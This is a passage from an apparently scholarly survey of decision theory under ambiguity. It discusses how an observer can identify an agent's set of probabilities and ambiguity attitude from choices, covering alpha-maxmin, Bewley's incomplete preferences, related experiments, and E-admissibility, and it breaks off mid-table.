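The expanded set contains every point reached by starting at one member of the original set, moving to another, and continuing in the same direction until the total distance is k times the distance between them. For α₂ = 1 and α₁ = 0.75, k is 1.5. Starting at 0.35 and moving 1.5 times the distance to 0.65 leads to 0.8, and the same movement in reverse, from 0.65, leads to 0.2, as in the table. A mirror-image condition holds for values below one half. Choices therefore show whether alpha is above or below one half.

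For Ellsberg's urn, the same factor widens the probability range for green from [1/6, 1/2] to [0, 2/3]. Siniscalchi gives this as an example of one ranking with two representations. An agent with alpha 0.75 that takes seriously the possibility of no green balls makes the same choices as a maxmin agent that is sure there are at least 15.

Having three or more states restricts these equivalences in some cases. Suppose an agent considers every possible probability over rain, snow and dry weather, and its alpha is 0.75. It values an act at three quarters of the act's worst utility plus one quarter of its best. A $100 bet on rain is worth 1/4 to this agent, and so is a $100 bet on snow. An even mixture of the two gives a half chance of $100 in rain or snow and nothing in dry weather, so it is worth only 1/8. A maxmin agent would like the mixture at least as much as either bet, so the observer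 can rule out maxmin. Frick and colleagues' condition excludes every other alpha for this agent too, because a smaller alpha would need a set larger than the set of all probabilities, and a larger alpha would need a smaller set that expanded into the whole triangle of probabilities over the three states, and neither set exists.

With three states, an agent with alpha one half is also less easily mistaken for an expected utility maximiser. Frick and colleagues cite a result by Rogers and Ryan (2012) that such an agent looks like one only if its set of probabilities is symmetric about a central point. With two states the set is an interval, which is always symmetric about its midpoint, but with three it can be a triangle, which has no such centre. For example, an agent with alpha one half that considers every probability over rain, snow and dry weather values a $100 bet on each at 1/2, but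 no single probability distribution gives three exclusive events a chance of one half each.

### Larger menus and new evidence

If an agent always takes the act it ranks highest, offering it more than two acts at a time does not separate alpha from the set. Any given act has the same value under two equivalent representations, so the same act is best under both in any menu. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) study people who choose from all the portfolios they can afford, and point out that even choices from these infinite menus cannot separate alpha from the set. Larger menus can help only with agents whose choices do not all come from one complete ranking.

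New information is more useful here than it was for Ann and Ben. Frick and colleagues give an example with three states. One agent has alpha 1 and a set of probabilities that runs in a straight line from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The other has alpha 0.75 and a set that runs from (1/6, 5/12, 5/12) to (5/6, 1/12, 1/12). The second set is an expansion of the first, so the agents begin with identical preferences, and each values a bet on the first state at 1/3.

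Now suppose both agents learn that the third state has not occurred, and each revises every probability in its set by Bayes' rule. The maxmin agent's probabilities for the first state run from 1/2 to 4/5, so it values a bet on that state at 0.5. The other agent's probabilities run from 2/7 to 10/11, and it values the bet at 0.75 · 2/7 + 0.25 · 10/11, or about 0.44. Given a choice between this bet and a 0.47 chance of the same prize, only the maxmin agent takes the bet.

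Frick and colleagues treat this as a difficulty for the theory, since the agent's original preferences do not determine how it should choose after learning something. An observer can use it as additional evidence, even if alpha changes, because only two states remain and the choices identify the midpoint of the new interval, which is 0.65 for the maxmin agent and about 0.60 for the other. But the observer has to assume that the agent updates each probability separately by Bayes' rule, and cannot check this from choices alone without already knowing the set.

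### Unambiguous preference

Ghirardato and colleagues try to define the agent's set of probabilities without first choosing a decision rule. They say that an agent unambiguously prefers f to g if it weakly prefers f to g and mixing both with the same third act, in any proportion, never reverses that preference. If a mixture reverses it, the third act must have let the agent hedge one of the two acts or speculate on it, so ambiguity affected the comparison. Klaus Nehring proposed an equivalent idea in a 1996 talk.

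Ghirardato and colleagues assume all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except the preference for mixtures. They prove that there is a unique closed, convex set of probabilities such that the agent unambiguously prefers f to g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every probability in the set. They interpret this set as the ambiguity the agent perceives. They also show that the agent values each act at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility over the set. They interpret the weight on the lowest, which may differ between acts, as the agent's aversion to ambiguity.

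The three agents with w = 0.35 and W = 0.65 make the same choices, so any definition based only on choices must assign them the same set. Here that set is the interval from 0.35 to 0.65. The agent with alpha 0.75 considers 0.2 a possible chance of rain, but it unambiguously prefers a $100 bet on rain to a 0.25 chance of $100. In any mixture, it gives utility in rain a weight of either 0.35 or 0.65, and the bet is better than the lottery at both weights.

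The definition therefore treats all three as agents that consider only 0.35 to 0.65 and always judge by the worst case. This is a serious problem for interpreting alpha as an attitude to ambiguity. Ghirardato and colleagues had given axioms for a form of alpha-maxmin in which the agent's set of probabilities is the one revealed by unambiguous preference. In *The α-MEU model*, Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) show that the problem is general with finitely many states, where an agent can satisfy those axioms only if alpha is 0 or 1. A working version by Eichberger and colleagues adds an example with infinitely many states in which the axioms can hold.

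The agent that considers every probability over rain, snow and dry weather has a constant, intermediate alpha of 0.75. But its unambiguous preferences reveal a smaller set, in which each state has a probability of at most 0.75. When alpha is calculated from that set, it seems to vary between bets. The weight on the worst case is 2/3 for a bet on rain and 1 for a bet on rain or snow.

Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations. An agent may be aware of ambiguity but disregard it, and under their definition such an agent perceives none. For example, an agent with alpha one half and an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 would be assigned the single probability 0.5. They also attribute every violation of independence to ambiguity, although people often violate independence when all the chances are known. To correct for this, an observer would need to know in advance that some events are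 unambiguous. Ghirardato and colleagues say that readers may prefer another name for what they call the perception of ambiguity. That seems fair, since their set summarises how the agent's valuations vary between acts, whatever the cause.

Siniscalchi objects that the definition still partly assumes a rule. The definition gives a unique set only because it represents unambiguous preference by agreement among all the probabilities in the set. The same unambiguous preferences can also be represented in other ways, with different sets, as maxmin preferences can.

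### Plausible priors

Siniscalchi instead looks for individual probabilities that the agent's choices reveal. A probability P is a plausible prior if there is a convex collection of acts, including every act that gives the same lottery in all states, on which the agent's preferences fit expected utility with P and with no other probability.

The agents with w = 0.35 and W = 0.65 have two plausible priors. They choose like expected utility maximisers with a 0.35 probability of rain when comparing acts that pay at least as much in rain as in dry weather, and with a 0.65 probability of rain when comparing acts that pay at least as much in dry weather as in rain. In the urn, one plausible prior gives green a chance of 1/6 and blue a chance of 1/2, and the other swaps these chances. Both priors fit the maxmin and the alpha 0.75 descriptions of the agent.

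Siniscalchi's theorem adds an axiom, No Local Hedging, to those that Ghirardato and colleagues assume. Informally, two acts with nearly the same payoff in every state cannot hedge each other's risks. An agent that satisfies the axioms has a unique, finite set of plausible priors, and it values each act by its expected utility under one of them. The set of priors that Ghirardato and colleagues derive is then the convex hull of these plausible priors.

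Plausible priors also have the weakness that they can change with the agent's attitude to ambiguity even when its set of candidate probabilities stays the same. Siniscalchi describes them as independent of that attitude, and notes that an agent who judges acts by their best case has the same two plausible priors as a maxmin agent with the same set. But his own results show that this fails for intermediate values of alpha, the weight on the worst case, where each plausible prior is a weighted average of a worst-case and a best-case probability. If the set runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the plausible priors are 0.2 and 0.8 when alpha is 1, 0.35 and 0.65 when it is 0.75, 0.44 and 0.56 when it is 0.6, and only 0.5 when it is 0.5.

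One can reply that this objection assumes a set behind the choices that the choices never reveal, while plausible priors at least correspond to how the agent evaluates particular acts. That is a good reason to use plausible priors to summarise behaviour, but it does not help an observer who wants to know whether the agent takes a 0.2 chance of rain seriously. Frick and colleagues show that an observer could identify both alpha and the set by also seeing which preferences the agent holds firmly and which it expresses only when forced to choose.

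Some agents have no plausible priors. When an agent's probabilities form a disc, almost any change to the act shifts the worst case slightly, so no collection of acts is large enough to single out one probability. A maxmin agent whose set is a thousand-sided polygon nearly filling that disc has a plausible prior at each of the thousand corners, even though an observer could hardly tell the two agents' choices apart.

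### The smooth model

Siniscalchi's axioms also exclude the smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. An agent in this model assigns a weight μ(P) to each candidate probability P, and values an act at

V(f) = Σ μ(P) · φ(expected utility of f under P),

where the sum runs over the candidates. The weights describe the agent's uncertainty about which candidate is right. The function φ describes its attitude. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximises expected utility using the average of the candidates, and if φ flattens out as expected utility rises, the agent dislikes variation between them.

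An observer again has trouble telling wide disagreement between the candidates from strong aversion to it. Suppose one agent gives equal weight to 0.3 and 0.7 as chances of rain and has φ(x) = √x. It values a $100 bet on rain at ((√0.3 + √0.7)/2)², or about 0.479. Another agent, which gives equal weight to 0.2 and 0.8 and has the less curved φ(x) = x^0.79, also values the bet at about 0.479.

Unlike the equivalent alpha-maxmin agents, these two value some acts differently, but the difference can be too small for any realistic experiment to detect. For example, they value an act with utility 1 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather at about 0.7467 and 0.7468.

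Another difficulty is that φ applies to expected utilities, whose units are arbitrary. Suppose φ(x) = −e^(−γx), where a larger γ means greater aversion to ambiguity. Doubling every utility and halving γ leaves every choice unchanged, so the observer can identify only the product of γ and the utility scale. Dembo and colleagues note this about a version that earlier researchers fitted to experimental data. Comparing two agents' aversion to ambiguity therefore requires a convention for putting their utilities on the same scale.

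### A test with portfolios

Dembo and colleagues examine which of these models fit people's choices, using data from an experiment by David Ahn, Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv (2014). Each of the 154 subjects made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget between three securities, each of which paid one token in one of three states. Subjects knew that state 2 had a 1/3 chance, but knew only that states 1 and 3 had a combined chance of 2/3. Prices varied between decisions.

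Ellsberg's pattern can appear in these choices. Suppose the security for state 1 is cheaper than the one for state 2, but the subject buys more of the one for state 2. If the subject assigns each state a single probability and never chooses a clearly worse distribution of payoffs, state 1 must have a probability below 1/3. If the subject also buys more of the security for state 2 when the one for state 3 is cheaper, state 3 must have a probability below 1/3 too. The two probabilities would then add up to less than the required 2/3. A subject can also avoid the ambiguity completely by buying equal amounts of the securities for states 1 and 3.

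Almost no subject's 50 choices fit a model perfectly, so Dembo and colleagues give each subject a score for each model. They shrink every budget by the same proportion, which removes some of the alternatives the subject passed over, until the choices fit the model. A score of 0.9 means the budgets have to shrink to 90% of their size, which can be interpreted as the subject wasting up to 10% of the budget through inconsistent choices.

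The models are nested, so adding requirements can only lower the score:

- Any continuous utility function over portfolios that increases with each payoff.
- A utility function that also treats states 1 and 3 alike and respects the known chances. Dembo and colleagues call this the multiple-prior class, and it includes both alpha-maxmin and the smooth model when these treat the two states alike.
- A utility function that treats all three states alike, as if each had a probability of 1/3, but need not take the form of expected utility.
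- Expected utility with a probability of 1/3 for each state.

They also score alpha-maxmin separately. It lies between expected utility and the multiple-prior class in generality, but neither it nor the model with a single equal probability is a special case of the other. The table shows the percentage of subjects who scored above each threshold.

| Model | Above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
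| Multiple-prior class | 83.1 | 68.2 | 38.3 |
| Alpha-maxmin | 70.8 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Equal probabilities, any suitable utility | 66.2 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
| Better of the previous two for each subject | 74.0 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| Expected utility | 53.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |

The most general model fitted only 20 subjects perfectly. The multiple-prior class fitted one subject perfectly, and neither model with equal probabilities fitted anyone perfectly. Alpha-maxmin scored higher than the model with a single equal probability for 66 subjects, lower for 69, and the same for 19. Trying unequal probabilities for states 1 and 3 did not materially improve the fit of the single-probability models.

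Some of the advantage over expected utility is automatic, since a more general model can never score lower. To check whether the multiple-prior class was only fitting errors, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who followed the equal-probability model but made random mistakes. The extra freedom raised scores more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones, which suggests that many real subjects were responding to ambiguity. This check supports the class as a whole, but not alpha-maxmin in particular. Dembo and colleagues did not score the smooth model separately, because that would require assuming specific forms for μ and φ.

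One subject with an especially clear response to ambiguity almost always bought nearly equal amounts of the securities for states 1 and 3, and scored 0.66 for expected utility, 0.85 for alpha-maxmin and 0.93 for the multiple-prior class. Most subjects were closer to expected utility. Nearly all the best-fitting values of alpha were below 0.65, and the median was slightly above one half.

These estimates of alpha assume that the subject considers every way of dividing the 2/3 between states 1 and 3. A subject with an estimated alpha of 0.6 might do this and give the worst case a weight of 0.6, but the same choices also fit a maxmin agent that considers only probabilities from about 0.27 to 0.4 for each of these states.

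## Incomplete preferences and what a forced choice conceals

An agent that follows maxmin or alpha-maxmin ranks any two acts, even when one is better under some of its probabilities and the other is better under others. Another agent with the same set of probabilities might not rank the two acts in such a case. If it has to choose anyway, an observer can easily mistake its choice for a preference.

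### Unanimity preference

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, describes an agent that strictly prefers f to g only when

Σ P(s) · u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) · u(g(s)) for every P in its set C.

Under unanimity preference, an agent prefers one act to another only if the first is better under every probability the agent considers. Suppose the agent's probabilities of rain run from 0.25 to 0.75. It prefers a $100 bet on rain to a 0.2 chance of $100, and it prefers a 0.8 chance of $100 to the bet. It has no preference between the bet and a 0.5 chance of $100, because the bet is better if the probability of rain is 0.75 and worse if it is 0.25.

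Bewley starts from Anscombe and Aumann's theory and drops the requirement that the agent rank every two acts. The agent must still rank lotteries when it knows the state, and the ranking must be the same in every state. Its strict preferences must be transitive and continuous, mixing two acts with the same third act must preserve the preference between them, and an improvement in any state must make an act better. Bewley proves that such an agent follows unanimity preference for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probabilities that each give every state a positive chance. If the set has only one member, the agent maximises expected utility.

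*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) proves a version for weak preference that allows infinitely many states. It also shows that the agent's preferences fit only one closed, convex set and, up to positive affine rescaling, only one utility function.

This uniqueness again depends on state-independent utility. Without that assumption, the rescaling that turned Ann's numbers into Ben's can be applied to every probability in the set at once, which changes the set without changing any preference.

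### Why the preferences reveal only the convex hull

Let d(s) = u(f(s)) − u(g(s)) be the advantage of f over g in state s. The agent prefers f if the average advantage Σ P(s) · d(s) is positive for every P in its set. Now add to the set a weighted average of two members, P = t · P₁ + (1 − t) · P₂. The average advantage under P is

t · Σ P₁(s) · d(s) + (1 − t) · Σ P₂(s) · d(s).

If both sums are positive, this one is too, so the new member never removes a preference. Enlarging the set can't create a preference either, so the agent's preferences stay the same.

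In the rain example, an agent with only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 has the same pairwise preferences as one with the whole interval between them. The table uses the earlier utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 for $0, $45 and $100.

| Act and lottery | Act's advantage if rain has probability 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 bet on rain, or a 0.2 chance of $100 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Act |
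| $100 bet on rain, or a 0.5 chance of $100 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | None |
| $45 in rain and $100 in dry weather, or a 0.65 chance of $100 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Act |
| $45 in rain and $100 in dry weather, or a 0.8 chance of $100 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | None |

The advantage at 0.5 always lies between the other two, so it never decides whether the agent has a preference.

The two agents may still have quite different opinions. One may have heard two forecasts and be sure that either 0.25 or 0.75 is right, while the other also takes 0.5 seriously. They can also differ about how events are related. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75, and that its tosses are independent. The chance of two heads is then 1/16 or 9/16. An even average of the two distributions gives each toss a 1/2 chance of heads but gives two heads a chance of 5/16, whereas independent tosses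 would give 1/4. Pairwise preferences cannot show whether the agent's set includes this average, although choices from larger menus can under some decision rules.

Pairwise preferences exclude every probability outside a closed hull. For any such probability Q, some act f has higher expected utility than some act g under every member of the hull, but lower expected utility under Q. For example, the agent prefers the bet on rain to a 0.22 chance of $100, so its set cannot include a 0.2 probability of rain.

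### Why three states require more general acts

An observer can find the lowest and highest probability that the agent's set gives an event by comparing a bet on the event with lotteries for the same prize. These two numbers determine the set's convex hull when there are two states, but usually do not determine it when there are three.

In Frick and colleagues' updating example, the maxmin agent's set of probability distributions is the line segment from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Suppose the three states are rain, snow and dry weather, in that order. The probability of rain then ranges from 1/3 to 2/3, and the probabilities of snow and dry weather each range from 1/6 to 1/3. The distribution (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) falls within these ranges but is not in the set, because every distribution in the set makes snow and dry weather equally likely.

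To discover this, the observer has to compare snow with dry weather directly. One such comparison is between a $100 bet on dry weather and an act that pays $100 in snow and gives a 0.01 chance of $100 in any other weather. An agent that follows unanimity preference with this set prefers the second option, because the small extra chance breaks the tie between snow and dry weather under every probability in the set. An agent whose set also included (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) would have no preference between the two.

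Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, study comparisons in which one event is at least as likely as another if every probability in a set agrees. Comparing events is not always enough to identify the set. If an agent thought snow exactly twice as likely as dry weather, comparing bets on the two would show only that it thought snow more likely. The observer would also have to offer choices such as one between a half chance of $100 if it snows and a sure $100 if it is dry.

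The probability distributions over three states form a triangle, and each strict preference excludes the part on one side of a straight line. Comparing bets with lotteries gives only lines parallel to the triangle's sides, so it could only enclose Siniscalchi's disc in a hexagon. General acts give lines in every direction, and these can trace the outline of any closed, convex set.

### How an agent without a preference chooses

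The observer needs to know when the agent has no preference, but an agent that must choose always picks something. The table shows four ways an agent whose probabilities of rain range from 0.25 to 0.75 might choose between acts it cannot rank.

| How it chooses when it has no preference | When it takes a $100 bet on rain over a lottery on $100 | What an observer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| It uses one probability from its set, 0.4 | When the lottery's chance is below 0.4 | It maximises expected utility and gives rain a probability of 0.4 |
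| It takes the act with the better worst case | When the chance is below 0.25 | It follows maxmin |
| It tosses a coin | Always below 0.25, and half the time between 0.25 and 0.75 | It is indifferent or makes mistakes |
| It keeps what it already has | Below 0.25 if it starts with the lottery, and up to 0.75 if it starts with the bet | It dislikes change |

Forced choices alone can never reveal the mistake in the first row. Gilboa and colleagues point out that if an agent's forced choices satisfy the expected utility axioms and respect the preferences that hold under every probability in its set, it chooses as if it held only one of those probabilities.

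Bewley favours the behaviour in the last row, which he calls inertia. He regards it as an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not implied by it. It gives his theory testable predictions. For example, two people who follow it will bet against each other on rain only if the lowest probability one gives to rain exceeds the highest probability the other does. This might explain why people often disagree about what to do but seldom bet on who is right.

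### Telling indecision from indifference

If an agent is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to either should determine its choice, but if it cannot compare them, a small improvement may change nothing. Suppose the agent in the table has the bet on rain, follows Bewley's inertia assumption, and refuses to exchange the bet for a 0.5 chance of $100. If it were indifferent, it should accept a 0.51 chance, but it refuses until the chance exceeds 0.75.

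A single refusal doesn't show that the agent is undecided, because the agent might prefer the bet. Bewley observes that anyone who chooses one option over another either will or will not accept a small bribe to reverse the choice. If we treat every choice as evidence of a preference, we will therefore never find two options that the agent cannot compare.

An observer can get round this by running the test in both directions. Suppose the same agent starts with a 0.5 chance of $100 and refuses to exchange it for the bet on rain plus a small bonus. If the agent had complete preferences that did not depend on what it already had, the two refusals would imply that it finds the bet at least as good as a 0.51 chance of $100, and a 0.5 chance at least as good as the bet plus the bonus. Since a 0.51 chance is better than a 0.5 chance, the agent would have to prefer the bet without the bonus to the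 same bet with it. Incomplete preferences explain the refusals without this contradiction, but so would a general reluctance to trade or an inability to notice small improvements. The observer can check for the latter by making the improvements larger.

In 2006 the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a broader distinction based on comparisons with other options. If an agent is indifferent between two options, each should compare the same way with any third option. The agent in the example prefers a 0.5 chance of $100 to a 0.3 chance, but has no preference between the 0.3 chance and the bet on rain. It therefore cannot be indifferent between the 0.5 chance and the bet.

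Other designs let the agent avoid choosing. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, also in 2006, let subjects pay a small amount to postpone committing to an option. Someone with a clear preference has no reason to pay, and neither does someone who is indifferent, since either option would do. But a subject with complete preferences might still pay, hoping to learn something useful before deciding.

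Offering a coin toss between the two options can also help. A maxmin agent values a toss between the bet on rain and a lottery on $100 at the average of their two values, so it will choose the toss only if it is indifferent between the bet and the lottery. In a series of lotteries with rising chances of winning, this can happen for just one. The same is true of any agent whose preferences are complete and satisfy certainty independence, Gilboa and Schmeidler's condition on mixing acts with a lottery. An agent that chooses the toss for a range of lotteries must violate completeness or certainty independence.

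### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of the participants in their first experiment made choices inconsistent with complete preferences that satisfy certainty independence. These participants may have incomplete preferences, or they may have complete preferences that violate certainty independence. Someone with complete preferences of this kind might, for example, like randomising because it reduces their exposure to unknown chances.

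Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to understand these choices. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* reports that about half of the subjects behaved consistently with a generalisation of Bewley's model. Distorted weighting of probabilities, mistakes and intransitive indifference could not explain the pattern, which persisted when the experimenters varied the prize in the ambiguous option. These results are better evidence for incompleteness than a range of coin tosses alone would be, though fitting a model does not show that the subjects felt unable to compare the options.

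In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 subjects select as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift-card pairs. One menu determined each subject's payment. Subjects who had selected everything on that menu received one of its options at random. Those who had selected only some options could later choose one of them without penalty, but choosing any other option reduced their cash payment. Subjects selected both options in 16% of the two-option menus.

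Gerasimou interprets selecting both as indifference, which follows if the subject maximises utility. But a subject who could not compare two pairs of gift cards might also have selected both, and this design would not distinguish the two cases.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked about indecision directly. Each of their gambles paid one sum if Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later was a verb and another if it was not. In their main sample, 639 people compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. One paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and the other paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. In one treatment, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say they did not know, while in the other they had to choose.

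Subjects who are free to say "I don't know" may do so to save effort. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore told them that an algorithm would use their unforced answers to predict which of two other gambles they would prefer, and would pay them accordingly. The algorithm would ignore any pair they said they could not rank, so saying "I don't know" protected them from a bad prediction but also gave it less data. This incentive is imperfect because subjects knew little about how the algorithm worked. However, they took longest over the pairs they said they could not rank, which suggests that they were not just trying to finish quickly.

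In the unforced treatment, 39% of subjects said at least once that they did not know, on average for 3.3 of their 50 comparisons. Such answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti chose many of the gambles to be hard to compare, so these figures are not estimates for everyday decisions. In a further treatment with more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76% of subjects reported at least one pair they could not rank.

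On Nielsen and Rigotti's interpretation, the forced treatment suggests much more indecision. Nearly all subjects (95%) reversed themselves at least once, strictly preferring one gamble when they were free not to choose and taking the other when they had to. These reversals were most common in the comparisons that other subjects most often said they could not rank. Random mistakes could produce the same pattern, because people with complete preferences would also tend to reverse their choices, and to feel unsure, when two gambles are close in value. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that mistakes or changing preferences may explain some of the reversals, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of incompleteness.

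Nielsen and Rigotti also asked subjects how likely the word was to be a verb and whether they were certain of their answer. Among the 47% who were uncertain, 43% reported at least one pair of options they could not rank, against 36% of the others. When other subjects were told the chance, either 1/3 or 1/2, about the same share reported incompleteness as in the main sample. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the indecision came from imprecise tastes, here an uncertain attitude to risk, rather than from imprecise beliefs.

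This finding complicates the use of Bewley's theorem, which assumes that the agent can rank all lotteries. Suppose an agent is certain that rain has a probability of 0.5, but its candidate utilities for $45 run from 0.4 to 0.7. If it prefers an option only when every candidate utility ranks that option higher, it has no preference between $45 and a $100 bet on rain. An observer who took u($45) to be 0.6 would wrongly conclude that the agent's probabilities of rain included some above and some below 0.6. The observer can avoid this mistake by asking the agent to compare the bet only with lotteries on the same $100, since those choices don't depend on the utility of $45. Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2021) propose incentive schemes that measure the incompleteness of beliefs and of tastes separately.

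### Combining firm preferences with forced choices

An observer learns more from seeing both which preferences an agent holds firmly and what it chooses when forced than from seeing either alone. Gilboa and colleagues describe a policymaker who works with advisers. She could justify some of her preferences to any reasonable person, and these may be incomplete. Her final choices are complete because she must eventually decide, and for these she needs only to be sure that nobody could convince her they are wrong.

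They assume that her firm preferences satisfy axioms like Bewley's and connect them to her forced choices by two conditions. Consistency requires her to follow her firm preferences when she is forced to choose. Caution requires her to choose a lottery with known chances over an uncertain act unless she firmly regards the act as at least as good. Together with some basic conditions on her forced choices, these assumptions imply that a single set of probabilities determines both her firm preferences, by unanimity, and her forced choices, by maxmin.

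Caution is a demanding condition, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent rules out no probability distribution over the states, and an act has utility 1 in every state except one, where its utility is slightly below 0. Caution requires her to choose a certain utility of 0 over the act.

Frick and colleagues replace Caution with a weaker condition. If f has both a worst case and a best case at least as good as those of g, as judged by the agent's firm comparisons with lotteries, then the agent must either choose f or be indifferent. They prove that its forced choices then follow alpha-maxmin, with the same set of probabilities as its firm preferences. The set is unique, and so is alpha unless the set contains only one probability.

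For the three agents whose forced choices were identical in the earlier alpha-maxmin example, firm preferences make the difference visible.

| Alpha | Firmly prefers a $100 bet on rain to lotteries with a chance below | Firmly prefers lotteries to the bet with a chance above | Switches in forced choices at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.875 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

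The firm preferences show the lowest and highest probability of rain, and alpha then follows from the forced choices:

α = (highest probability − switching point) / (highest probability − lowest probability).

For the last agent, this gives (0.8 − 0.35)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.75.

With more states, the observer needs only some of the agent's firm preferences. Frick and colleagues point out that firm preferences between acts with at most two outcomes reveal the lowest and highest probability of every event, which is enough to calculate alpha. The agent's forced choices between general acts then determine the whole set, unless alpha is one half.

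Finding out which preferences are firm is difficult. Frick and colleagues suggest charging the agent a small amount for the option to revise a choice, as in Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment. Gilboa and colleagues would let the agent state its firm preferences, and say that choices alone may not reveal them.

A mistake here can bring back the original ambiguity. Suppose a maxmin agent has probabilities of rain from 0.35 to 0.65 but calls a preference firm only when one option is much better. When comparing a bet on rain with lotteries, it might report a firm preference only if the lottery's chance of winning is below 0.2 or above 0.8. The observer would then infer a wider set and an alpha of 0.75, as for the last agent in the table. The calculation is correct only if the agent uses the same set of probabilities for its firm preferences and its forced choices.

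Firm preferences may also follow a rule other than unanimity. In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that prefers f to g only if the worst case of f is better than the best case of g. When g is a lottery with known chances, this rule matches unanimity preference, because the lottery's expected utility is the same under every probability. The rules can differ when both acts are uncertain. If the agent considers probabilities of rain from 0.25 to 0.75, it has no preference between a bet on rain and the same bet with a small bonus in every state, whereas under unanimity preference it would always take the bonus.

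## What choices from three or more options add

Under unanimity preference, an agent that is sure the chance of rain is either 0.25 or 0.75 has the same pairwise preferences as one that also considers every value in between. Choices from menus of three acts can distinguish the two agents, but only if they follow a suitable rule for choosing among acts they cannot rank.

### Permissible and rejected acts

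A choice function records which acts in each menu an agent regards as permissible and which it rejects. If the agent permits several acts, it may be content with any of them, or it may lack the information to choose between them. De Bock (2020) adopts the second interpretation in *Archimedean Choice Functions*. On this view, the agent has made a judgement about the acts it rejects but may have no opinion about the rest.

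An agent that follows unanimity preference rejects one of two acts only if it prefers the other. Two rules extend this idea to menus of three or more acts. The economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley studied maximality, and the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility, where "E" stands for expectation. U_P(f) denotes the expected utility of f under the probability P.

- Maximality permits f if, for every other act g in the menu, there is some P in the set with U_P(f) ≥ U_P(g).
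- E-admissibility permits f if there is some P in the set with U_P(f) ≥ U_P(g) for every other act g in the menu.

Maximality lets the agent use a different probability for each comparison, whereas E-admissibility requires a single probability under which the act f is at least as good as every alternative. With only one alternative, the two rules are the same. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes that in larger menus, maximality permits every act that E-admissibility permits and may permit more. De Bock proves that the rules agree on every menu only if the agent's set of probabilities has just one member.

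### Three acts and three rules

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, compare these rules with maxmin in an example that fits the weather bets. The agent's probabilities of rain run from 0.25 to 0.75, and $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0. The acts are:

- f, which pays $100 if it rains;
- g, which pays $100 if it is dry;
- h, which gives a 0.4 chance of $100 in any weather.

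The expected utilities of f and g can each be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, while h's is always 0.4. The table shows which acts each rule permits.

| Menu | Maxmin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| f and g | f, g | f, g | f, g |
| f and h | h | f, h | f, h |
| g and h | h | g, h | g, h |
| f, g and h | h | f, g, h | f, g |

The pairs distinguish maxmin from the other two rules, because only a maxmin agent rejects a bet on the weather when the alternative is h. But the pairs can't distinguish maximality from E-admissibility.

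In the menu of three, maximality permits h because h is better than f if the probability of rain is 0.25, and better than g if it is 0.75. E-admissibility rejects h because no probability makes it the best of the three. The act h is at least as good as f only if the probability of rain is at most 0.4, and at least as good as g only if it is at least 0.6.

An agent that rejects h from this menu is sure that f or g is better than h, without being sure which. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, interpret all rejections this way, as preferences joined by "or". A list of pairwise preferences can't express this, because its members are joined only by "and". It can include both "f is better than h" and "g is better than h", but not the weaker claim that at least one of them is.

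### A test menu for every probability

Seidenfeld and colleagues use this feature of E-admissibility to show that choices can identify any set of probabilities, convex or not. For every probability distribution P over finitely many states, they construct a menu from which the agent's choices reveal whether P is in its set.

Suppose first that P gives every state j a positive probability pⱼ, and let m be the smallest of these. The menu contains a lottery that gives a chance m of $100 whichever state occurs. It also contains a bet on each state j, which gives a chance m/pⱼ of $100 if j occurs and nothing otherwise. Under P, the bet on state j gives an overall chance pⱼ · m/pⱼ = m of $100, so all the acts are equally good and an agent with P in its set permits all of them.

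Any other distribution Q gives some state j a higher probability than P does, because both sum to one. Under Q, the bet on j is worth qⱼ · m/pⱼ, which is more than m. The lottery is therefore among the best acts only under P, so an agent that follows E-admissibility permits it only if P is in its set.

For example, suppose the observer wants to know whether an agent's set includes the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for rain, snow and dry weather. The smallest probability is 0.2, so the menu contains the four acts below. The last column shows their values under another distribution, under which the bet on snow is better than the lottery.

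| Act | Value under (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Value under (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 chance of $100 in any weather | 0.2 | 0.20 |
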